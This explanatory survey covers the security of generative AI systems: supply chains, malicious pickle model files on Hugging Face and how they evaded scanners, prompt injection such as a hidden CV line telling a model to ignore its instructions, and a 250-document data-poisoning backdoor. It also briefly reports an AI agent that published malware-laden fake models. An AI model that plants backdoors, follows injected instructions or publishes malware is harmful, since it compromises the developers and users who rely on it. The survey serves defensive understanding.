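# Cybersecurity foundations for trustworthy generative AI

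## What a generative AI system is made of and why it gets harder to secure

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or program code in response to a request. Its core is a model, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its *weights*, which are learned numbers, often billions of them, stored in files. To be useful, a model needs data, hardware to run on, surrounding software and, increasingly, connections to tools and outside services. A *generative AI system* is the model together with all of these.

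Customers and regulators want to know whether a generative AI system is accurate, private or safe, and any answer assumes that nobody has tampered with the system or stolen from it. If a hospital tests a model in May and an intruder then replaces the model file, the test results do not apply to the model the hospital runs in June. The *security base* of a generative AI system is the minimum set of protections on which every other claim about its trustworthiness depends.

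Security engineers try to protect three properties. *Confidentiality* means that only people with permission can read the information, *integrity* that nobody can change data or programs without permission, and *availability* that the system works when its users need it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing security controls for AI to protect all three. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because a September 2026 executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the language of US agencies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST catalogue of attacks, uses nearly the same headings for generative AI, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. It also has headings for misuse, where someone uses a system for harmful purposes that its maker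 tried to prevent, and for attacks through suppliers.

### From training data to an answer

An employee might ask a company's internal AI assistant to find the supplier contracts that expire this quarter and email the list to the purchasing department. The assistant would then search the company's files, write the list and send the email. *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) lists an internal assistant that draws on company documents as the first use NIST wants to cover. It includes two versions, one in which the company runs the model on its own machines and one in which an outside provider runs it.

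An AI developer gathers text from the web, licensed archives and other sources, removes duplicates and low-quality text, and splits the rest into *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model processes and generates. Training then adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make it better at predicting the next token. Further rounds of training use sample answers and rankings that show which of several replies are better. The result is a *checkpoint*, one or more files containing the weights.

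The company can rent access to a model over the internet or download one. Suppose it downloads one from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Its engineers may add an *adapter*, a small extra set of weights trained on company material, and may store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on cheaper chips. A program called an inference engine then loads the model and any adapter onto graphics processors.

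Software splits the company's documents into passages, and a second model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the employee asks about contracts, a search program finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and pastes them into the *prompt*, the text the model receives, along with the developer's standing instructions and the employee's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

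The model then writes its answer, token by token. To send the mail, it produces a structured request, which an ordinary program outside the model carries out. That program may well be an *MCP server*, which offers tools or data to a model through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. A model that uses software tools to act over several steps is an *agent*. A filter may check the text before the employee sees it, and logs of the exchange may go into later training.

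*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, an April 2026 paper by Cesarano and Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, sorts all this into four layers. Three follow the story above: data acquisition, training, and the integration and running of the finished model. The fourth is a shared base for the other three, which includes the operating system, graphics processor drivers, monitoring tools, *containers* (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run) and the build systems that assemble and install new versions.

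### Ways in, and the standard defences

The company wrote almost none of this. Its *AI supply chain* consists of the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and services used to build the assistant, and the parties that provide them. Official guidance divides the components into the same six categories. Much of the software comes as packages. A package that another piece of software needs is a *dependency*, and it is a *transitive* dependency if the software needs it only through another package. For example, if the company installs A, A needs B, and B needs C, then C runs on the company's servers without anyone there knowing about it. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victims through a component they already trust. In March 2026, for example, attackers planted malicious code in the AI package LiteLLM.

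Other attacks target what the model learns or reads. *Data poisoning* is planting material in training data to change what a model learns. This can create a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model passes ordinary tests. *Prompt injection* needs no access to training. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, such as in a contract that a supplier sends to the company, and the model follows that text as an instruction even though it came from an untrusted source. The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. An intruder may also bypass the model and steal *credentials*, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity and grant access. For example, someone who steals the assistant's key to the mail server can send mail without having to trick the model.

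Most of the defences are older than generative AI. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. The company can compute the hash of the checkpoint it downloaded and compare it with the one the publisher posted, but this helps only if the attacker could not also change the posted hash. A *digital signature* addresses that weakness by proving cryptographically who vouched for a file and that the file has not changed since. *Provenance* is a verifiable record of where a component came from and how it was made. A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, and an SBOM for AI also lists models and datasets. When a bad package is reported, a company with an SBOM can look up whether it runs that package.

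Two further defences limit the damage when something goes wrong anyway. *Least privilege* means giving a person, program or agent only the access its task needs. For example, an assistant that answers questions about contracts needs permission to read contracts, but not to read salaries or delete anything. *Isolation* means running a program where it can reach only what someone has explicitly allowed.

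### Counting the software

To measure how much software a generative AI system involves, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack, a set of programs that could together make up a complete system. They listed the jobs the system must do, such as storing passages for search or coordinating a training run, and had a large language model propose open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. Then they fixed a version of each project and used package managers, the tools that install software, to work out what other software each one needs.

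The result was 48 projects with 82.6 million lines of code. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing all the indirect dependencies gives 11,508 transitive packages and another 309 million lines, for a total of about 392 million. For every line chosen deliberately, other packages bring in nearly four more. The shared substrate is the largest layer, with 51 million of the 82.6 million lines and most of the transitive dependencies. A compromise there affects data collection, training and the running model at once.

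These figures are only a rough guide to size. A different choice of 48 projects would give different totals, and few companies run all 48 themselves. The company in the example leaves data collection and base model training to its supplier, so it has to trust the supplier's software indirectly. In other respects the count is too low, because the dependency graph omits transitive dependencies of components written in C and C++, as well as software that programs load only while running, such as graphics drivers. Lines of code are also a poor measure of danger, since an attacker needs only one package that runs with the right access.

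The number of packages still matters. Suppose each of the 11,508 packages independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being compromised in a year. The chance of at least one compromise would be 1 − 0.99999^11,508, or about 11%. For 48 packages at the same rate, it would be about 0.05%.

The rate in the formula is invented. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the company has logged 1,233,219 malicious open-source packages since 2019, but this is a vendor's own count, and it doesn't give the probability that a good package will be compromised. The formula also assumes that compromises are independent, which is unrealistic because one password stolen from a maintainer can give an attacker access to dozens of packages. If compromises cluster like that, quiet years are more common than the formula suggests, and bad years are worse.

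### Parts that nobody can read

An auditor with enough time could in principle read all 392 million lines, but couldn't check the weights that way. Cesarano and Monperrus define an *artifact* as any lasting object that the software in the chain produces or uses, and distinguish symbolic artifacts from trained ones. A symbolic artifact, such as a training script or a prompt template, specifies behaviour in explicit logic. An engineer can inspect it, compare two versions or regenerate it from source. A trained artifact, such as a checkpoint or an adapter, holds its behaviour in learned numbers, and nobody can tell what the model will do by looking at them. Cesarano and Monperrus derive four gaps from this distinction, each a property that engineers can give ordinary software but cannot yet give AI systems.

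The *verifiability* gap concerns whether an outsider can establish that an artifact is what its producer claims. For ordinary software, the strongest check is a reproducible build: an independent party compiles the same source in the same environment and should get a bit-for-bit identical file, so a different hash exposes tampering. Training lacks this check because two untampered runs of the same procedure produce different weights. Graphics processors schedule their work in varying order, which changes how sums are rounded, and the tiny differences compound over millions of steps. If an attacker breaks into a legitimate training cluster and produces a checkpoint with a backdoor, the checkpoint still leaves with a valid signature and record of origin. Retraining on clean machines would not prove tampering, because the weights would have differed anyway. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking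 the repeatable steps, such as data preparation and format conversion, by hash and reserving special monitoring for training itself. This seems sensible, but outsiders must still trust whoever ran the training, which is the most important step.

*Versioning* is the ability to pin a system to a known working combination of parts and return to it later. Package managers do this for code, but no comparable tool records that an adapter fits only the exact checkpoint it was trained against, or that a search index works only with the model used to build it. When an outside provider hosts the model, the customer may have no old version to return to. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months, while customers had no earlier version to select and no public list of changes.

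When part of an AI system fails, the system keeps running and returns plausible but worse answers, whereas ordinary programs tend to give an error message that points to the broken part. This is the *observability* gap. Suppose that within two weeks the company rebuilds its search index, tightens a filter and edits the standing instructions, and the assistant gets worse. Unless someone recorded which version of each part produced each answer, nobody can tell which change caused the decline. Cesarano and Monperrus describe this mainly as an engineering nuisance, but it also helps attackers, because tampering that slightly degrades answers looks like everyday drift.

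The fourth property, *traceability*, is the ability to list everything an artifact came from and everything that came from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-text pairs that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible, but nobody could list them all because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it. An SBOM for AI describes single components and, on this account, does not yet record which ones were derived from which.

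Better record-keeping would considerably narrow the middle two gaps, at least inside one company. Traceability across companies is harder to achieve because companies protect trade secrets and fear liability, and verifiability is harder because of the way training works.

### What growth adds

*Generative AI Security* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2024) is an early argument that generative AI is harder to protect than older machine learning, which typically did one job such as translation. It names four differences: generative AI develops capabilities in training that nobody designed, accepts outside input in more places, connects more deeply to other software, and has greater economic value. Later work has provided evidence for most of these points and made others more precise.

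Suppliers have multiplied, and Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched open-source code for the names of 16,977 of these models that a security scanner had publicly flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) in at least one project, and references in more than 5,000 code repositories altogether. They then mined a subset of 1,156 Python files for recurring ways of loading the models, and none of the patterns they found included a provenance check. A flag does not prove an attack, and a search for common patterns will miss the rare developer who does check. Still, the result strongly suggests that people habitually download models and accept the loading software's default settings.

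The number of possible connections between programs grows faster than the number of programs. Ten programs can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. In most companies, the document store and the mail system had little to do with each other until someone connected an assistant to both. After that, text in one can lead to actions in the other. Zhu and colleagues observed that it had become common to join programs that previously could not work together, and often to give the model direct access to all of them.

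Deciding how much access an agent should have is difficult. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is finished. Under least privilege, the agent could only open that issue and write in the comment box. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare such permissions in advance. The permissions the browser agent needs depend on each request, so nobody knows them until the user has typed it. Christodorescu and colleagues found that, in practice, an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the task needs them.

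Generative AI systems also attract attackers because they are valuable. A leading model's weights are worth stealing in themselves. Zhu and colleagues expected early and insecure systems to cluster in health care, customer service and software engineering, where both the savings and the damage from a break-in are largest.

The two remaining difficulties have less to do with size. One is that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers learned to prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database engine can never treat the text as a command. A language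 model has no second channel. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and approve the candidate, the line arrives in the same form as the recruiter's own instructions.

Developers can train a model to favour some instructions over others, or mark which passages are data. David C grants that this makes attacks harder but doubts that it will ever stop them fully. Christodorescu and colleagues note that users often want an agent to act on what it reads. For example, an agent learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation, which is text from outside. A rule against following anything found in data would block many attacks but also make the agent much less useful. Even a model that obeyed no outside instruction would still base its output on outside text, so a false example in a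 document could lead it to call a tool with the wrong values.

The other difficulty, unreadable weights, causes practical problems beyond the four gaps. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour while the base weights stay untouched, so a hash check on the base model would pass. Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software, where an engineer finds the faulty lines and issues a patch. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2024 that different abilities may be entangled in the same weights, which makes it difficult to remove one behaviour without disturbing others.

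### How far ordinary software security reaches

A good reply to all this is that AI systems are still software, and most of what protects software protects them too. NIST takes this view. Pillitteri and Vassilev told their audience that the controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". As an example, they list measures from NIST's existing catalogue against model poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model: least privilege, control over configuration changes, integrity checks, scanning for malicious code, monitoring and supply-chain controls. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* adds that the security of an AI system is closely tied to the infrastructure it runs on, where many organisations already apply these controls. Christodorescu and colleagues provide some further support, having examined eleven real attacks on agents and matched each to a breach of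 an established principle.

The reply is strong on the growth in suppliers. Fixed versions, hashes, signatures and SBOMs were made for this problem, and Nguyen and colleagues largely documented a failure to use them. Higher value also calls for more money and care, not new techniques. The reply holds only partly for connections and access. Christodorescu and colleagues cite Progent, a system that checks every tool call against a written policy. In one evaluation, it cut the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2%. But someone has to write the policy, and the GitLab example shows how quickly the right policy changes.

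The reply does not resolve the problems of the single channel and the unreadable weights. Classic security guarantees depend on a component that enforces a rule every time. For instance, a processor can mark an area of memory as data, and nothing in that area will ever run as a program. A model trained to refuse injected instructions does so only with some probability. If it resists 99 attempts in 100, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Vassilev, who presented NIST's case for familiar controls, is also the first author of the catalogue of attacks. He and his colleagues write there that the statistical nature of machine learning opens routes of attack beyond those that ordinary software faces. The two positions are compatible, because known controls can cover most of the system and still leave its central component without a guarantee.

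Known controls can still limit what a deceived model can do. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that behave the same way every time, and passes on the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading an email from a stranger, for example, would have only the access that the stranger has. CaMeL, a research design that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone and keeps untrusted text from altering them, but this makes the agent less able to adapt to what it finds. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C advises that the job may not be a good one for a language model.

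## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

A model checkpoint downloaded from Hugging Face contains the numbers that make up the model. In some common file formats, it can also contain code that runs while the file is being opened. An attacker who uploads such a file can take over an engineer's computer before the engineer has used the model.

### How opening a file can run a program

While a model runs, its weights sit in the computer's memory as part of a larger structure of layers and settings. To save the model, software has to turn this structure into a sequence of bytes, a process called *serialisation*. Loading the model reverses it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the file formats into two groups. Data-based formats have fixed fields that a file can only fill in, while code-based formats store instructions for rebuilding the structure. Pickle, which comes with the programming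 language Python, is code-based. It is convenient because it can save almost any Python object. PyTorch, the main software library for building models, uses it by default.

A PyTorch file is normally a ZIP archive with a pickle inside. PyTorch passes the pickle to an interpreter, which reads its instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack. Most instructions only put a number or a word on the stack, or combine several items into a list. But an import instruction fetches a function from the computer's Python software, and a call instruction runs that function with values from the file. When the interpreter reaches the stop instruction, it returns the top item on the stack as the loaded model.

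Legitimate model files also import and call functions. For example, a file may name a PyTorch function that turns raw bytes back into a table of weights. An attacker instead names a function that passes commands to the operating system, and supplies the command. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* notes that a pickle cannot contain a new function, only refer to functions that the computer already has. This restriction offers little protection, because Python has a built-in function that runs any text as a program. The attacker's program gets the same access as the person who opened the file, which for an engineer may include credentials for the company's servers.

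Other formats have the same weakness. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several, including joblib, dill and H5. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

### The uploads of 2024 and 2025

The security company JFrog checks new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, from February 2024, reports roughly 100 models with harmful code in their files. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of the flagged models were PyTorch models.

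JFrog looked closely at one of them, goober2, which a new user named baller423 had uploaded. Loading it opened a *reverse shell*, which connected the victim's computer to the attacker's and let the attacker run any command on it. The attacker's address belonged to a South Korean research network, so the uploader may have been a researcher. After goober2 disappeared from the site, JFrog found the same code in another model, with a different address and a notice not to download it. JFrog then let a decoy computer containing fake passwords connect to the attacker's server. The connection ended after a day, and the attacker had sent no commands.

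The number of criminal uploads was probably lower than JFrog's figure of 100. JFrog says it counts only models with real, harmful code, but it also reports that most of the "malicious" code came from researchers and bug hunters who wanted to show that they could run something. One of their files opened the calculator on a Mac. Hugging Face's scanner marked suspicious files as "unsafe", but people could still download them. The platform blocked one related model after several users reported it.

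Early in 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, found two models with reverse shells that Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged. The uploader had packed them in the 7z format instead of ZIP, which ReversingLabs considers the likely reason Picklescan missed the code. The 7z format also made the attack less useful, because PyTorch's ordinary loading function couldn't open the files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than a real campaign.

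The two models exposed another fault in Picklescan. In both, the pickle broke off with an error shortly after the malicious instructions. ReversingLabs imitated this with a harmless pickle that wrote a text file to disk, inserting one stray byte just before the stop instruction. Picklescan checked whether the whole pickle was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, so it reported an error without flagging any danger. Python, which doesn't check in advance, carried out every instruction up to the stray byte and wrote the text file before reporting an error. ReversingLabs reported the two models to Hugging Face on 20 January. The platform removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken pickles.

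### How common such files are

Hugging Face keeps each model in a *repository*, a folder that also holds settings, documentation and sometimes code. Kellas and colleagues studied repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% of them contained a pickle file in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but they left out everything older than July 2025. The two figures suggest that newer models use pickle less, but they don't measure how fast its use is declining. The most popular pickle file in the newer sample came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

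Malicious files are rare. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found 400 among more than a million models. Qin and colleagues manually checked the 21 pickle files in their sample that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" and found them all harmless. They also found nothing malicious in 685 files without a valid scan result, but they did not manually check the 2,998 files with the milder label "caution".

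### Scanning

Picklescan reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, lists the functions the file would import, and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face's documentation warns that this isn't foolproof. Kellas and colleagues tested a similar tool, ModelScan, on 84 malicious files, and it missed nine. Five of the nine used functions not on its list, and three fetched more code only while running.

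A scanner can also read a file differently from the program that loads it, as happened with the broken pickles. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on seven files that exploit such differences, and none of the scanners examined any of them.

False alarms are a bigger burden in daily work. A function's name often reveals little about its purpose, and many harmless image-recognition models call a Python function that attackers also use. Picklescan wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it could read, or 25.4%. If 400 files in a million were malicious and a scanner with this error rate caught them all, it would also raise about 254,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 640 would be real. An engineer would probably stop checking the alarms after a few dozen.

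Qin and colleagues built DITTO, which tries to judge how a file uses a function. It follows PyTorch's own loading path, records each suspicious import and call without running it, and asks a language model whether the result looks like ordinary loading. On their own collection of 1,051 files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. At that false-positive rate, about one alarm in 18 would be real in the example above. This is a large improvement, but attackers have not yet had time to adapt. The language model reads text that the attacker wrote, so prompt injection seems an obvious attack to try.

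### Restricting the loader

PyTorch also has a *weights-only* setting, which stops the interpreter from importing whatever the file names and lets it call only a short list of functions needed to rebuild plain tables of weights. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by mikaylagawarecki on the PyTorch developers' forum, announced that the setting would be on by default from version 2.6. The post mentions an intern at ByteDance who had attacked the training of large models there, partly by putting code into checkpoints.

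In the test by Kellas and colleagues, weights-only loading blocked all 84 malicious files. It also blocked 95 of 252 harmless ones because they needed functions outside its list of allowed functions. Some users and library developers turn the setting off. The developers of Flair, a language-processing library, disabled it in their own code because their models would not load otherwise, so anyone who follows Flair's instructions loses the protection. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues propose, creates a separate list for each library from the library's source code. It also blocked all the malicious files, along with 51 of the harmless ones.

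Weights-only loading has itself had serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a file could run code even with the setting on. The flaw affected every version of PyTorch up to 2.5.1 and was fixed in 2.6.0, so it exposed people who had turned the setting on before it became the default. In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) described a flaw in all versions before 2.10.0 that let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code that way. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) describes a flaw in a different loading path in version 2.10.0, which only someone with access to the machine can exploit. Weights-only loading is well worth using, but only in a current version of PyTorch.

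### Formats that cannot hold code

Hugging Face released a data-based format, *safetensors*, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds a model's weights and the labels a program needs to put them in the right place. Hugging Face and two developers of open models, EleutherAI and Stability AI, had the security firm Trail of Bits audit the format.

A scanner has to decide whether a file's instructions would do harm, and because no list of harmful instructions is complete, a new trick works until someone adds it to the list. Safetensors avoids this problem because the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loading program treats whatever bytes an attacker writes into the weights as numbers. That program may still contain a bug that a malformed file could exploit, but engineers can fix a bug, whereas pickle calls functions by design. Weights-only loading is closer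 to safetensors than to a scanner because it allows only approved functions. Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine approved functions into something harmful, though they knew of no such attack.

Safetensors protects only people who load the safetensors file. Many repositories also keep the old pickle file for older programs. If a model exists only as a pickle, someone has to open it to convert it.

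The safest place to open an unverified PyTorch file is an isolated machine with no credentials, valuable files or network connection. Without a network, a reverse shell can't connect to the attacker. The engineer can then save the weights as safetensors and move only the new file to the company's systems. Qin and colleagues opened their unverified PyTorch files in an isolated container. A container is convenient, but it shares its host's operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape.

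Loading a file in isolation is a less reliable way to tell whether it is malicious. ModelTracer, a tool that loads a file and monitors what it does, missed 40 of the 84 malicious files in a test by Kellas and colleagues. It flagged only a few kinds of action, which did not include reading or changing the user's files.

### The rest of the download

Attackers have also begun to put malicious code in repository files other than the model itself. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that copied an OpenAI model and included instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers had probably inflated the download count. Hugging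 Face has since disabled access to the repository.

In November 2026, JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models of this sort (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). One repository had no weights and triggered no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Software that loads models usually requires permission before it runs code from a repository, but this check can fail too. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image, video and audio models. Diffusers fetched a repository in two steps and checked for code only after the first. An attacker who changed the repository between the two steps could get code past the check. Version 0.38.0 fixed the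 flaws in May 2026.

GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, is data-based like safetensors. It also contains a *chat template*, which determines how the software presents each message to the model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories that found five with malicious GGUF files, which had 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software doesn't read. The attacker later changed the template so that the model's answers included a command to unpack and start the program. The Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that loading the model and chatting with it did no harm because the user still had to run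 the command. The other three repositories contained hidden instructions for AI agents, which can run commands without a user. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the models but that one copy was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site.

A model's weights can make it behave harmfully even if every file in its repository is free of malicious code. For example, someone could train a programming model to leave a security hole in its code whenever a certain company's name appears in the request. The weights would still be ordinary numbers that safetensors stores like any others, and a valid signature would show only who published them. Trend Micro notes that tools for analysing code are poorly suited to finding such backdoors. In this example, the malicious code doesn't exist until the model writes it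 for an employee, who may then install it on the company's servers.

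## The 250-document data poisoning experiment

Someone can plant a backdoor in a model's weights without touching the model file. *Pretraining*, the first stage of training, uses text collected mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can put pages online and hope that a developer's software collects them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues reported that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tried, including one trained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers had long assumed that this would take an enormous number of pages.

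### Why size seemed to protect

Earlier experiments gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more data, so the same percentage meant more poisoned text. A widely used rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, recommends about 20 tokens for each *parameter*, or weight. Under this rule, 0.1% of the data for a model with 600 million parameters is about 7,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it is about 155,000. If attackers needed a fixed share, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

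Getting text into a dataset already looked feasible. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes two attacks and examines them on ten popular datasets. The first exploits the fact that many dataset makers, for reasons of cost, privacy and law, publish a list of web addresses instead of the content. Anyone who controls one of those addresses can change its content after the list is published, so later users download something the makers never saw. The second attack, *frontrunning*, targets datasets built from copies of a site such as Wikipedia that are made on a predictable schedule. The attacker edits an article just before it is copied, and the edit stays in the dataset even if a volunteer soon reverts it on the site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens,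 which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

### The experiment

Souly and colleagues, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. To separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model and dataset. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every version three times, producing 72 models.

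The researchers planted a *denial-of-service* backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish after it reads a trigger but write normally otherwise. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Anthropic explains that the team chose gibberish partly because it can be measured right after pretraining. A backdoor that inserts flaws into code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training for coding.

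To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the *perplexity* of the results. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives the probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has high perplexity because each token is unlikely given the ones before it. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

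With 250 documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 for every model size. It was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes. The attack failed with 100 documents. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents. It took 100 to 125 in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models. In the smallest model it took 150 to 250, whether the model trained on half the normal amount of data, the normal amount or double.

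The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or about one token in 619,000.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share formed by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
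| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

### Why the share mattered so little

Souly and colleagues note that more clean data could dilute the poison, but that larger models learn from fewer examples. In the runs with half and double the data, a fourfold change in clean data hardly moved the point at which the same model learned the backdoor, which suggests that dilution is weak even when model size stays the same. A likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence against what the poisoned ones taught it.

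A series of tests that took less computation used a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway checkpoint and varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many were in the same *batch*, the group of texts the training software uses to compute one adjustment of the weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

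The pattern also held in *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The German backdoor reached a success rate above 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples in total or 100,000. They fitted a formula to these runs, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

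success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

By this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so applying this one to much larger datasets would be risky.

The poisoned share of the training data does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a set fraction of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a vary with model size and training time. Clean text counteracts this kind of damage everywhere, so adding clean data should reduce it.

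### How far the result reaches

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's frontier models, and nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant at their scale.

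Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get such documents collected and past the developer's quality filters, which would probably remove hundreds of random tokens in a row. Anthropic argues that access has always been the attacker's main obstacle, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

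This is a good reason not to conclude from "250 documents" that anyone can poison a model, but getting text into training data may be easier than it sounds. The estimated 0.27% of Dolma is about 1,700 times the share that 250 documents formed in the largest run. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, identify public discussion pages as another place to plant text and offer a method for estimating how much of it survives collection and filtering. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit that found material from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl, a public web archive used for AI training. Pravda spreads propaganda rather than backdoors, but text designed to create a backdoor could reach training data the same way.

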